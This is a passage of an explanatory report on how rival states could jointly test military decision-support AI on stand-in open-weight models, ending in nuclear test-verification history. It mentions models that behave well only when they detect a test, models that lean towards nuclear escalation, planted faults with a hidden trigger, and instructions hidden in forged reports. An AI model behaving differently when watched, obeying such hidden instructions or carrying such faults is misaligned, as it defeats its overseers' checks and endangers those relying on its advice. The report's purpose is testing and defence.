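# Joint Demonstrations of Military AI Testing on Neutral or Surrogate Models

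## What a joint test on a stand-in model is, and what it could show

A joint demonstration of military AI testing is an exercise in which two or more states run a test procedure together, or watch one another run it. The procedure is the set of written steps, scenarios, tools and pass marks that testers use to judge an AI system. Rival states will not open their military AI to each other, so they would run the procedure on a stand-in, or surrogate, which is a model that a state can safely show and that resembles the secret one in some respect. A model that anyone can download would be suitable.

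Joint testing has partial precedents. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiment, and in recent years the AI safety institutes of several friendly governments have tested models together. Neither the United States nor China had announced anything comparable for military AI by the end of November 2026.

An army could test a public model impeccably in front of foreign guests and never apply the same test to the system it uses. How worrying this is depends on what the guests think they have learned.

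### Testing a military AI system

Armed forces test AI to find out, before lives depend on it, whether a system does what they bought it for and how it fails. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices*, which summarises a white paper that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts wrote over nearly two years of unofficial talks. The paper lists 22 practices, among them starting tests at the design stage and continuing them for as long as the system is in use. Testers should also work under conditions as close as possible to real operations, attack the model and its data as an enemy would, and identify possible catastrophic errors in advance.

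A decision-support model might be a language model that reads reports during a crisis and drafts courses of action for a commander. It fires no weapons, so the danger lies in its advice. War on the Rocks (2026) cites research in which some language models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, leaned towards nuclear options in simulated crises. The article also says that in spring 2026, during American military operations against Iran, Washington and Beijing came close to war over a false AI-generated intelligence report. A test team would want to know whether the model pushes its users towards force when the evidence does not justify it.

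The team might write several hundred crisis scenarios, such as a collision at sea, a missile warning based on one faulty sensor, or a satellite that goes silent. It would put each scenario to the model more than once, since a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Graders would place every answer on a scale from diplomatic contact to nuclear use. The team would then compare the results with a pass mark set beforehand, such as unwarranted advice to use force in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

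How much a pass shows depends on the number of scenarios tested. If the model gives bad advice with probability p, the chance that it passes all n independent scenarios is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 percent and n at 300, that chance is about 5 percent. So 300 passes without a failure support, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, a failure rate below roughly 1 percent, but only for scenarios like those tested. A commander who worries about one bad recommendation in ten thousand needs some 30,000 passes without a failure, or a better-designed test.

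The model is only part of what needs testing, because the fielded system, meaning the one a military actually uses, also includes the surrounding software, the data and the operators. CNAS's summary lists three additions that testers of language models should examine in particular: training on people's ratings of the model's answers, fine-tuning (further training on selected material), and retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Any of these could make a cautious model rash. The summary also rightly treats the pairing of human and machine as part of the test, because a tired officer who accepts the first option on the screen can make mediocre advice dangerous.

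### Why a state keeps its own system out of sight

If a government gave a rival a copy of its decision-support model to examine, the rival could question it thousands of times, learn how the government's staff is likely to read a crisis, and search for a forged report that would set off a false alarm. The test data are as sensitive as the model, because scenarios that draw on real intelligence reveal what the government's sensors can detect and which sources are reporting. A list of known failures would show an attacker how to make the model fail. Even good results carry a risk, because a rival might use a record of consistently restrained advice to judge how far it could push the government.

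War on the Rocks lists this reluctance to disclose capabilities, along with the difficulty of detecting cheating, among the obstacles to arms control for AI. The reluctance also complicates testing, because the practices that make a test worth running (operational data, realistic conditions, determined attacks) draw most heavily on secrets. The 2024 white paper proposes that states publish aspects of how they test. A state could do that without much harm, but it could hardly publish scenarios built from recent intercepts. Using a stand-in model avoids the secrecy problem but loses some realism.

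### Choosing the stand-in

A state might offer a retired version of its own system as the stand-in, or train a model specially for the exercise. The simplest choice is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download and run. Each side can examine its own copy before the exercise and repeat the test at home afterwards.

A neutral model is a stand-in that both sides can obtain and examine and that neither side secretly uses. A retired military model does not qualify, because the visitors would have only the host's word for what it is. Both sides can easily obtain and examine a public open-weight model, but it is harder to establish that neither secretly uses it, since either army might have built its own system on it and would have no reason to say so. The demonstration would then be more relevant to the fielded system, but also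 riskier, because a weakness the visitors found in the public model might well survive in the military one.

A joint test on a stand-in model is a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes a rival's conduct easier to interpret without limiting any weapons. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 is the standard example. Such measures are easy to agree on and easy to abandon. In 2023, according to War on the Rocks, Russia stopped sharing the information about its armed forces that the Vienna Document, a European confidence-building agreement, provides for. Verification is more demanding, since it means checking, without relying on trust, that a state does what it has declared. If a state declares that it tests every decision-support model for escalatory advice, a demonstration on a public model may make the declaration more believable, but it would not verify that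 the state runs those tests.

### Five claims that a demonstration might support

Imagine that a host government runs its escalation test on an open-weight model while a rival's experts watch, and that everything goes well. The visitors might go home believing any of these:

1. The method works.
2. The host state can run it.
3. The method would work on the host's fielded system.
4. The host ran it on that system.
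5. The host acted on the result.

A host that acted on a test result must have run the test, and so must be able to run it. The reverse does not hold, because a government could have an excellent test and staff who know how to run it, but never use it on its own systems. Using a test does not prove that the test is good either, since a government could apply a useless one to every system it owns.

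To show that the method works, the organisers need models whose faults they already know. They could take forty copies of the open-weight model and train twenty of them to favour escalation, without telling the testers which. If the test flags eighteen of the twenty faulty copies and one of the twenty sound ones, both sides will have observed a detection rate of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, on a small sample. A clean result on a single unaltered model is much weaker evidence, because a test that passes every model would give the same result.

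Visitors could judge the host's competence by watching its testers work. They would want the host's own staff to run the procedure on scenarios new to them, and a second team to get the same results from the same model. But the visitors could not easily tell whether they had watched the host's ordinary testers or the only few people in the country who can do the job, which matters for a military with dozens of systems to test.

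Whether the method would work on the fielded system depends on how closely the stand-in resembles it, so the organisers need to test the method on varied versions of the stand-in. They could fine-tune the public model on military texts, connect it to a store of documents and put officers in front of it under time pressure, repeating the test after each change. If the detection rate stays around 90 percent throughout, there is some reason to expect it to hold on a secret system with similar parts. If it falls to 50 percent once the document store is attached, there is much less reason. The visitors cannot easily check how similar the parts are, because only the host knows what its fielded system is like. They have to take the host's description on trust or rely on their own intelligence gathering.

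Successful runs on a stand-in, however many, are not direct evidence that the host also ran the test on its fielded system, because that test would be a separate event on a different machine in a different building. The visitors would need a record of the test that they could tie to the system in use, with some assurance that nobody had swapped the model before or after. They would also need the record renewed regularly. CNAS's summary notes that AI systems receive frequent updates and that some go on learning after deployment, so a pass in March may not apply to the model the army has in June.

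Finally, suppose the host tested its own decision-support model and the model failed. Evidence that the host acted on the result could be a postponed deployment, retraining followed by a second test, or an order to keep the model out of nuclear planning. The failed test would not be enough, because a commander can read a damning report and field the system anyway. Rivals may learn some of what happened from budgets, doctrine or defectors, but they will not learn it by watching a public model pass a test.

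### Where the United States and China stood in late 2026

Official diplomacy has so far produced an agreement to talk. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to open a government dialogue on AI. They went further in Washington in September. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a channel for the two countries to communicate about AI incidents. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.) CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications.

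These are confidence-building measures in the strict sense. War on the Rocks notes that they restrain neither country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement. Military plans went ahead regardless. Frudd (2026) reports in *Bessent* that on 30 September US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in prepared remarks in New York that the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A joint test involves more than exchanging practices, since two delegations can trade test manuals without either watching the other run a test. It needs a model that both sides can access, a procedure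 that they run or observe together, and results that both can examine. Bessent's phrase "before their release" also fits commercial models better than military ones, which armies field without releasing them.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). His account is the main evidence for the agreement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains it. The Chinese foreign ministry's version mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems, according to the Czech news site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Neither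 government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed.

The decision-support model complies with such an understanding as long as a person signs the order, however reckless the model's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A test for escalatory advice addresses that danger in a way that a rule about human involvement alone does not.

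Washington may not want to go much further. VOA's report on the Shenzhen talks quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said at the summit that "we have to watch it". According to Frudd, he told Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes". A joint demonstration would be compatible with both positions, since it is voluntary and regulates nothing. But neither AsiaOne's report nor VOA's mentions any exchange of testing practices at Shenzhen. The two presidents are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

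## Who has proposed joint testing between rivals, and how a test would run

Most expert proposals would have rival governments tell each other how they test AI, and Treasury Secretary Bessent's plan to exchange best practices with China is similar. Some experts go further and want a shared set of test questions. A Chinese proposal, which an American think tank has urged Washington to explore, explicitly mentions joint testing. None of these proposals fully describes how two rival militaries would test the same model, so anyone judging the idea has to piece a design together.

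### Comparing methods on paper

A white paper that CNAS summarised in 2024 recommends that governments share lessons from building and using military AI, including how testing reduced risks and incidents. It also recommends that they consider which of its 22 practices could go into a legally or politically binding agreement. The experts involved met in an academic setting, so they could recommend such an exchange but not carry it out.

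A similar idea came from another unofficial dialogue, which the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* describes how military AI could start a crisis, and three other members of the dialogue replied. One of them, Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, suggested that the United States and China exchange testing principles and document their testing processes "(not code)" for AI in surveillance, command and control, and weapons. He also suggested that each side announce its exercises with AI-enabled forces and report the safety lessons afterwards.

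MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose a looser arrangement. Technical experts would exchange testing protocols and methods of red teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses), and neither government would concede anything in return. They call this "parallel", a term borrowed from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. Each country would test for its own reasons, so it could keep testing if the talks broke down, but it would also be free to do nothing.

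If the Pentagon gave a Chinese delegation its written procedure for testing a decision-support model, the delegation's specialists could check whether the procedure covers forged reports or tired operators, but they could not tell whether American testers follow it or whether it identifies bad models.

### Sharing the test questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with rules for scoring the answers, so that different people can compare models consistently. In *Benchmarking as a Path to International AI Governance*, Ian Reynolds of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, proposes that experts from several interested states write benchmarks for national-security AI. One would measure whether models that advise on foreign policy tend towards escalation. Another would check that an AI early-warning system performs as expected and has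 safeguards against an accidental nuclear launch. Lawyers could help write a third, on compliance with the laws of war.

Such benchmarks would give governments a common measure, but Reynolds does not say who would watch the tests or which models a state would submit. He does note that states could defeat the scheme by keeping quiet about systems that perform badly, or by staying out altogether to avoid revealing what they have.

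Two of his colleagues wrote the proposal that comes closest to the decision-support model. In CSIS's *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published before the May 2026 summit, Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan cite their own benchmark, on which several American and Chinese models leaned towards escalation. They ask both governments to test any AI that supports nuclear, military or crisis decisions before deploying it. They name five things to examine, and a test team could approach them roughly as follows:

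- For escalation bias, the team counts how often the model recommends force or threats that the facts do not justify.
- For country-specific bias, it runs each crisis twice with the countries' roles exchanged, and looks for different advice.
- For hallucination under uncertainty, it leaves out a fact that the answer needs and sees whether the model invents one.
- For adversarial prompting, it hides an instruction in a forged intelligence report.
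- For human agency, it checks whether the model offers alternatives and admits doubt, or steers the officer to a single option.

Jensen and Atalan say that neither government would have to share model weights, source code, classified data or sensitive military workflows. Each would test its own systems at home. Its rival would not see those tests, whereas a demonstration on a stand-in would let foreign observers watch a test of a system other than the one that matters. A state could do both, so that its rival could at least see what kind of test it claims to be running at home.

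### Public models as common ground

Kristy Loke, who studies China's AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, argued in The Wire China in June 2026 that open-weight models suit joint testing by countries that distrust each other, because researchers anywhere can inspect and test them. The United States and China already test open models separately. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, has tested DeepSeek's models for unsafe behaviour and compared them with American models. A think tank close to the Chinese government has evaluated 15 open coding models for misuse and other risks. Loke and Casper propose a joint technical working group, which might later agree on standards for high-risk open models.

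They worry that people will misuse public models, for instance in biology or hacking, so they want to check the public models themselves. A military test would use a public model only as a stand-in, so their argument about access applies there, but their argument about verification does not.

In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, recommends a working group of officials, scientists, companies and safety organisations. The group's tasks would include exploring what the Chinese side means by its proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could do serious harm. The United States would consult its allies before considering any joint mechanism. The report is about humans losing control of the most advanced commercial models, not military testing.

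Chinese scholars have been fairly open to the idea. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua backed joint discussions on evaluation and safety testing, and confidence-building measures for military AI, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026). In her reply to Sisson, she recommended that both sides first mark off the areas where they cannot cooperate, then start with low-sensitivity subjects such as safety principles and best practices. Her colleague Sun Chenghao argued in the same exchange that a state must be able to demonstrate human control, because in many systems the human merely gives formal approval. By that standard, the understanding on human involvement that AsiaOne reported from Shenzhen would need evidence that the human can actually intervene.

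Chinese state media have been more suspicious. Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* quotes a post by Yuyuantantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, which accuses Washington of trying to turn its own "safety boundaries" into default rules for the world. Some American writing supports this complaint. Reynolds, at CSIS, presents benchmarking partly as a way for the United States to lead in setting global norms. Beijing would be unlikely to accept a joint test if the Americans supplied all the scenarios and pass marks.

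### Why rivals might want to test together

A voluntary test does not need a treaty, and few specialists expect one. Kyle Chan of Brookings considers an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, was asked at a Brookings event in October whether arms control was a suitable framework. He replied that "the short answer is no" and suggested standards and guidelines instead.

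Even a guideline needs terms that both sides understand in the same way. Suppose both armies declare that they test their models for escalatory advice. One might count a recommendation to raise alert levels as escalation, while the other counts only advice to use weapons. Neither government would discover the difference until testers from both sides graded the same answers.

Each country also benefits from the other's competence. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) notes that in the early 1960s the United States shared basic designs for permissive action links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation, and the early ones were simple enough for American experts to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The United States was safer if Soviet weapons could not go off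 by accident, and it would be safer today if the Chinese army could spot a reckless model before relying on it.

Xiao adds that as AI becomes more autonomous and opaque, governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. An officer who has watched a model turn one faulty sensor reading into a recommendation to strike would at least consider a malfunction as a possible cause during a real incident. Reynolds, at CSIS, makes the more general point that repeated dealings between states can reveal common interests and make agreements easier to enforce. He draws on international relations research, and nobody has yet shown that its findings hold for military AI.

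### Objections and replies

#### Testing together gives secrets away

Bucknall and colleagues compared four areas of cooperation: research on verification, written protocols, shared infrastructure and evaluations. They asked whether cooperating on each would advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create an opening for sabotage. They judged evaluations and infrastructure harder to share than verification research and protocols, but did not advise rivals to avoid them.

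They give three reasons for the difficulty with evaluations. Testers have to get the best performance out of a model, and the techniques for doing so can improve it for any purpose. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers now build the instruction into some models. A test with a numerical score also gives a target to anyone who wants the dangerous ability. A team training a model to break into networks could use a hacking test to measure its progress. Finally, a joint exercise may require each side to give the other privileged access to its testing systems and models, and a hostile participant could tamper with them.

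How far this applies depends on the subject and the set-up. According to the same assessment, writing a benchmark together carries limited risk, and testing for false or biased content need not expose sensitive information. An escalation test on invented crises is arguably closer to a bias test than to a hacking test. If each side works on its own machines, most opportunities for sabotage also disappear.

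Adversarial prompting is an exception. A forged report that fools the public model may also fool a fielded one, so the two sides should probably use only attacks that researchers have already published. This restriction makes the method safer but takes it further from the realistic conditions that the CNAS dialogue recommended.

#### The show may reassure people who should stay worried

A model may behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Sheehan, speaking at the event that China Daily covered, named this as a subject for technical exchanges. If the stand-in does this, its good results will mislead the host as well as the guests. With a public model, both sides can at least check for this. They could present the same crisis once as an obvious test question and once among two hundred routine staff messages, then compare the model's advice.

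Visitors may also read too much into the host's willingness to take part. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the host tests its own systems. Suppose also that a government that tests would agree to a demonstration 80 percent of the time, and one that does not would agree 60 percent of the time, because a demonstration is an easy way to get publicity. The host's agreement should then raise the visitors' confidence that it tests from 50 percent to about 57 percent. If both kinds of government were equally likely to agree, the host's agreement should not change the visitors' confidence at all.

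The organisers can issue a narrow public statement saying, for example, that two teams obtained matching results from a named model and that nobody examined a fielded system. This helps with specialists but probably less with politicians and newspapers, since two governments that have just held a successful demonstration have every reason to advertise it. Much of the objection therefore still stands.

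#### The people who can test cannot decide

In May 2024, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss AI. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, and the conversation drifted towards politics and trade. They fear this will happen again and recommend delegations that include both senior officials and specialists.

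The gap is wider for military AI, because the civilian body that tests public models in the United States does not decide what the Pentagon deploys. Each side could send an officer with the authority to approve the model, scenarios and disclosures, and leave the testing to engineers. That would allow the exercise to go ahead, but it would not oblige either military to use the method at home.

#### Either side could use the results as a weapon

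Loke and Casper warn in The Wire China that governments may be tempted to turn safety standards against each other, which would be easy to do. Jensen and Atalan open their CSIS article with the escalatory tendencies of Chinese models, although they report that some American models were about as escalatory on the conventional part of their benchmark. A joint test that covered only DeepSeek would give officials in Washington an argument against Chinese exports, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse. The two sides could avoid this by testing one Chinese and one American model and agreeing beforehand that both teams will publish everything or nothing.

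### Four kinds of stand-in

The choice of stand-in settles much of what the visitors can learn and what the host may lose.

| Stand-in | What a joint test could show | What it could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Public open-weight model | Whether two teams get the same result from the same procedure | Little, unless one army has built its own system on that model |
| Public model tuned on unclassified military texts | Whether the procedure still works after the sort of change an army would make | Which texts and training methods the host finds useful |
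| Model with planted faults | How many known faults the testers find, and how often they raise a false alarm | Which faults the testers miss |
| Retired military system | Whether the procedure works on something an army really used | Data, design habits and weaknesses that the current system may share |

An unaltered public model is the easiest to agree on, but nobody knows its true faults. If both teams find that it gives escalatory advice in a fifth of crises, they have reproduced each other's measurement but may have made the same mistake.

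Tuning the model on field manuals, published doctrine and declassified exercise reports brings it closer to what a headquarters might use. One team could do the training and publish both the texts and the finished model, so that the other could check the file and repeat the work. The two sides might overlook that this would give a less experienced rival a valuable method for making a public model useful to a military staff. Bucknall and colleagues list this kind of one-sided gain among the main risks of cooperation.

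Planted faults (flaws that someone puts into a model on purpose) let the organisers calculate a detection rate, but the results can also reveal a team's weaknesses to its rival. Suppose the American team catches nineteen faults out of twenty and misses the one that appears only when a report mentions a particular island. The Chinese side would then know what kind of sabotage might get past American testers. A third party, such as a university in a neutral country, could plant the faults, keep the list and announce only the totals. But then the testers would not know which fault they had missed, so they could not use it to improve their method.

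Unlike the other stand-ins, a retired system has a service record. Its owner knows where it failed in use and could check whether the joint test would have predicted those failures. That would be better evidence about real military systems than any number of runs on a public model. But the owner would have to reveal the failures, and the system's successor may have the same weaknesses. Language models also change so fast that a system retired in 2024 may be a poor guide to one that entered service in 2026.

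The United States and China should probably start by testing an unaltered public model, then move on to copies of it with planted faults. If those rounds went well, they could test a tuned version. It seems very unlikely that either army would offer a retired system.

### A protocol put together from parts

Before choosing a model, the two sides have to decide which military use of AI to test. Sisson offers three ways to set priorities: the probability of a crisis multiplied by its harm, the number of foreseeable scenarios in which a type of system could start a crisis, and how soon the system will be ready for use. She concedes that there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. Sun finds readiness the most practical criterion. Decision-support models would rank high on readiness, since militaries and foreign ministries increasingly use language models.

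The protocol below is illustrative, and no government has adopted it. It combines elements of the proposals above with ordinary experimental practice, and it assumes one American and one Chinese team.

1. **Agree on the model and publish its fingerprint.** Both teams download the same open-weight model, and each computes a fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. If the published strings match, the teams have the same model. They also fix the instructions that precede each scenario, the amount of randomness in the answers and the number of times they ask each question.

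2. **Contribute scenarios.** Each team writes 100 invented crises, and they exchange the two sets at the same moment, so that neither can tailor its own to the other's. They write them after choosing the model, because a model that has met the questions in training can get an artificially good score. Each team may reject a few of the other's scenarios as unfair or too close to a secret. Together they check the translations, define an "escalatory" answer and settle how large a gap in the results will count as a disagreement.

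3. **Run the test separately.** The teams work at home on their own computers, so neither has to let the other into its systems. They can use public testing software such as Inspect, which the UK's AI Safety Institute developed. Bucknall and colleagues think that tools of this general kind probably do not expose sensitive national infrastructure. Both teams should run the whole test twice, to see how much their own results vary by chance.

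4. **Exchange sealed results.** Each team puts its answers and grades into a file and publishes the file's fingerprint. Once both fingerprints are public, the teams exchange the files. Neither can now change its grades to match the other's without changing the fingerprint. A team could still invent its results beforehand, but its rival has the same model and can repeat any suspicious part of the test.

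5. **Reconcile the results.** The teams compare their grades scenario by scenario and look for the causes of any differences. Then they publish a joint account that includes the disagreements they could not resolve.

This arrangement is less dramatic than bringing a rival's experts into the host's laboratory. Observers could still attend each run and would learn something about how the other team works. But they would add little assurance about the computation, because a visitor looking at a screen cannot tell what the machine is doing. With a public model, being able to repeat the test at home is a better safeguard.

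### When the two teams disagree

Suppose the teams run the 200 scenarios and open the files. The American team has graded 40 answers (20 percent) as escalatory, and the Chinese team has graded 58 (29 percent) that way. Both teams tested the same model, so the gap must come from chance or a difference in procedure.

A standard calculation treats the two sets of answers as independent samples. Taken together, the teams graded 98 of 400 answers as escalatory, a share of 0.245. The standard error, which measures how far the gap between the two shares would typically stray by chance, is

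√(0.245 × 0.755 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043.

The gap of 0.09 is therefore about 2.1 standard errors. If the two procedures were equivalent, chance would produce a gap at least this large just under 4 percent of the time, so the procedures probably differ.

The samples are not truly independent, however, because both teams used the same scenarios. It is better to count the scenarios on which they disagreed. Imagine that both teams graded the answer as escalatory in 30 scenarios. That leaves 10 scenarios where only the Americans did so and 28 where only the Chinese did. The usual test for paired results divides the difference between these two numbers by the square root of their sum:

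(28 − 10) / √(28 + 10) ≈ 2.9.

The evidence for a real difference is now stronger. With the same totals, the figure could range from 1.8, if the teams never flagged the same scenario, to 4.2, if the Chinese team flagged all 40 scenarios the American team did and 18 more. Some crises are more likely than others to draw a reckless answer from any model, so the teams would probably flag many of the same scenarios. The simpler calculation would then understate the disagreement.

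To find the cause, each team grades the other's answers without seeing the original grades. The number of escalatory answers might come out like this:

| | American graders | Chinese graders |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the American run | 40 | 55 |
| Answers from the Chinese run | 43 | 58 |

The Chinese graders flag 15 more answers than the Americans in both runs, while each team's count changes by only 3 between runs, so most of the gap comes from the grading. Perhaps the Chinese team counts a naval blockade as escalation and the American team calls it pressure. The teams would have to rewrite the scale with examples and then try it on new scenarios, because agreement on the old ones might show only that they had learned each other's views on those cases.

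If the numbers were reversed, they would look at the machines and settings. One team may have used slightly different instructions, or a translation may have turned "demand" into "request". Different chips can also do arithmetic slightly differently, which occasionally changes an answer.

Matching totals can also mislead. If the Americans flagged 40 answers and the Chinese 42, but only five scenarios appeared on both lists, the two procedures would have produced very different results despite nearly identical scores. And 200 scenarios are too few to detect a modest difference reliably. By the simpler calculation, each team would need about 1,100 scenarios to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing a true rate of 20 percent from one of 25 percent.

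Even if the two teams agree perfectly, their shared method may miss dangerous models, since teams with the same blind spot will agree with each other. The organisers can test for this by running copies with planted faults through the same protocol. A third party would prepare the copies, seal a list of the faulty ones, publish fingerprints of the copies and the list, and open the list only after both teams had submitted their verdicts.

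## Nuclear experiments on real tests and warheads, 1988 to 2000

Nuclear rivals have already measured parts of each other's arsenals. They began by measuring nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. The following year, American scientists placed a radiation detector on a missile launcher aboard a Soviet cruiser. In 2000, a Russian delegation at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory in New Mexico watched a machine measure a secret part of an American nuclear weapon and display only yes-or-no results.

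All three experiments used real explosions, warheads or weapon parts, so nobody had to ask whether a stand-in resembled the real thing. The 1988 experiment is still relevant to stand-ins, because seismologists had long struggled to apply what they knew from explosions in Nevada to those in Kazakhstan.

### The dispute over 150 kilotons

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, equal to 150,000 tons of TNT. The US Senate did not approve it until 1990. Both governments considered themselves bound by it in the meantime, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Soviets End Test-Verification Talks; Broad Progress Cited* reports that the delay was partly because the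 Carter administration thought the treaty did too little and the Reagan administration thought nobody could verify it adequately.

Some Americans believed that Moscow was already cheating. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, treated Soviet violations as fact. But the evidence came largely from seismographs outside the Soviet Union and depended on how analysts converted shaking into kilotons. The *Science* article *Test ban compliance* sets out the complaint that these distant readings were too inaccurate to verify the treaty. From 1983 the Reagan administration pressed for CORRTEX, a method that uses a cable close to the bomb, and wanted to use it at every Soviet test above 50 kilotons.

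More accurate instruments could not settle the whole dispute. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that verification is political as well as technical, because people disagree about how much risk of cheating is acceptable. A senator who thought a 165-kiloton test harmless would accept much less accurate measurements than one who thought it a serious breach.

### How to measure an underground explosion

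An underground explosion sends waves through the Earth, as an earthquake does. Stations around the world record the waves, and seismologists combine the readings into a magnitude, written mb. The magnitude rises with the logarithm of the explosion's yield (its force), so the conversion takes the form

mb = a + b log₁₀ Y,

where Y is the yield in kilotons. Analysts find a and b by fitting a line to explosions whose yields they already know. They can then read an unknown yield off the line. The difficulty is that a depends on the rock around the bomb and on how much of the wave's energy the rock deeper down absorbs, so a line that fits one test site may be badly wrong at another.

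CORRTEX measures the explosion from nearby, before its waves have traveled far through the Earth. Before the test, engineers lower a cable into the ground a short distance from the bomb. When the bomb explodes, a shock wave spreads through the rock and crushes the cable, starting at the point nearest the bomb. An instrument on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable and times their echoes from the crushed end. The echoes return sooner as the cable gets shorter, so the instrument can follow the shock wave for a few thousandths of a second.

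A larger bomb drives the shock wave outwards faster. In the same rock, the shock from an explosion eight times as powerful travels twice as far, and for twice as long, before it weakens to the same strength. Analysts therefore estimate the yield by comparing the recorded distances and times with curves for explosions of different sizes and choosing the best fit. They need to know the exact distance between the bomb and the cable and how the local rock responds to a shock. Most importantly, they need the other government to give them access to the site before the test.

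Distant seismic readings of a large Soviet test were uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6 if nobody had calibrated the test site, so a 150-kiloton explosion might be measured as anything from about 95 to 240 kilotons. Calibration could reduce the factor to about 1.3. Sykes (1991), in *Yields of Underground Nuclear Explosions at Azgir and Shagan River, USSR*, gives the same factor for CORRTEX at Shagan River, the area near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan where the Soviet Union held many of its largest tests. He adds that CORRTEX was unreliable for explosions smaller than several tens of kilotons. CORRTEX, the White House's preferred method, was thus no more accurate than seismology at a calibrated site, though it was a good way to do the calibration.

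### The two explosions of 1988

In 1987 specialists from the American and Soviet weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, the two sides decided to settle their argument about verification by checking each other's measuring methods on real explosions. Reagan and Gorbachev agreed to this at their Washington summit that December (White House statement, Reagan Library, 1988). Their foreign ministers signed the detailed agreement in Moscow the following May.

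The first explosion, codenamed Kearsarge, took place in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the second at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The governments had agreed that both would be between 100 and 150 kilotons, close to the limit they were arguing about. Each country let the other bring its own equipment and measure the yield on site, using the cable method and seismology.

Neither government published the results. Sykes found in 1991 that the yields were still classified, as were the yields the governments had exchanged for five earlier tests at each site. Under a National Archives schedule, the American test site's records of the experiment go to the archives 30 years after the treaty ends, following a declassification review. The best public figures come from an October 1988 New York Times report, which Sykes cites. It put the Soviet explosion at 115 kilotons by the American cable measurement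 and 122 by the Soviet one.

Scientists without access to the site reached similar figures. Sykes and Ekstrom, in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, combined two kinds of seismic wave and estimated 113 kilotons, using formulas that predated the explosion. Ringdal and Marshall (1989), in *Yield determination of Soviet underground nuclear explosions*, used records from stations in several countries and estimated 113 to 117 kilotons.

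These estimates differ by at most 8 percent, which is closer than expected given the usual uncertainties, so luck may have helped. Sykes and Ekstrom also got figures as high as 145 kilotons from surface waves alone. But the agreement between the two cable teams matters most, because they worked for opposing governments. If the American figure had been 115 and the Soviet one 180, the two sides would have learned that they could not rely on the method, or on each other's use of it.

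### How a legal Soviet test could look like a violation

An explosion at Shagan River produces a larger magnitude at distant stations than an equally powerful one in Nevada. For the south-western part of the Soviet site, Sykes fitted the formula

mb = 4.483 + 0.787 log₁₀ Y.

He used a difference of 0.351 magnitude units between that area and Nevada. Subtracting it gives the corresponding formula for Nevada:

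mb = 4.132 + 0.787 log₁₀ Y.

Now suppose that the Soviet Union explodes a bomb of exactly 150 kilotons. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the first formula gives

mb = 4.483 + 0.787 × 2.176 ≈ 6.196.

An analyst who uses the Nevada formula would work backwards from that magnitude:

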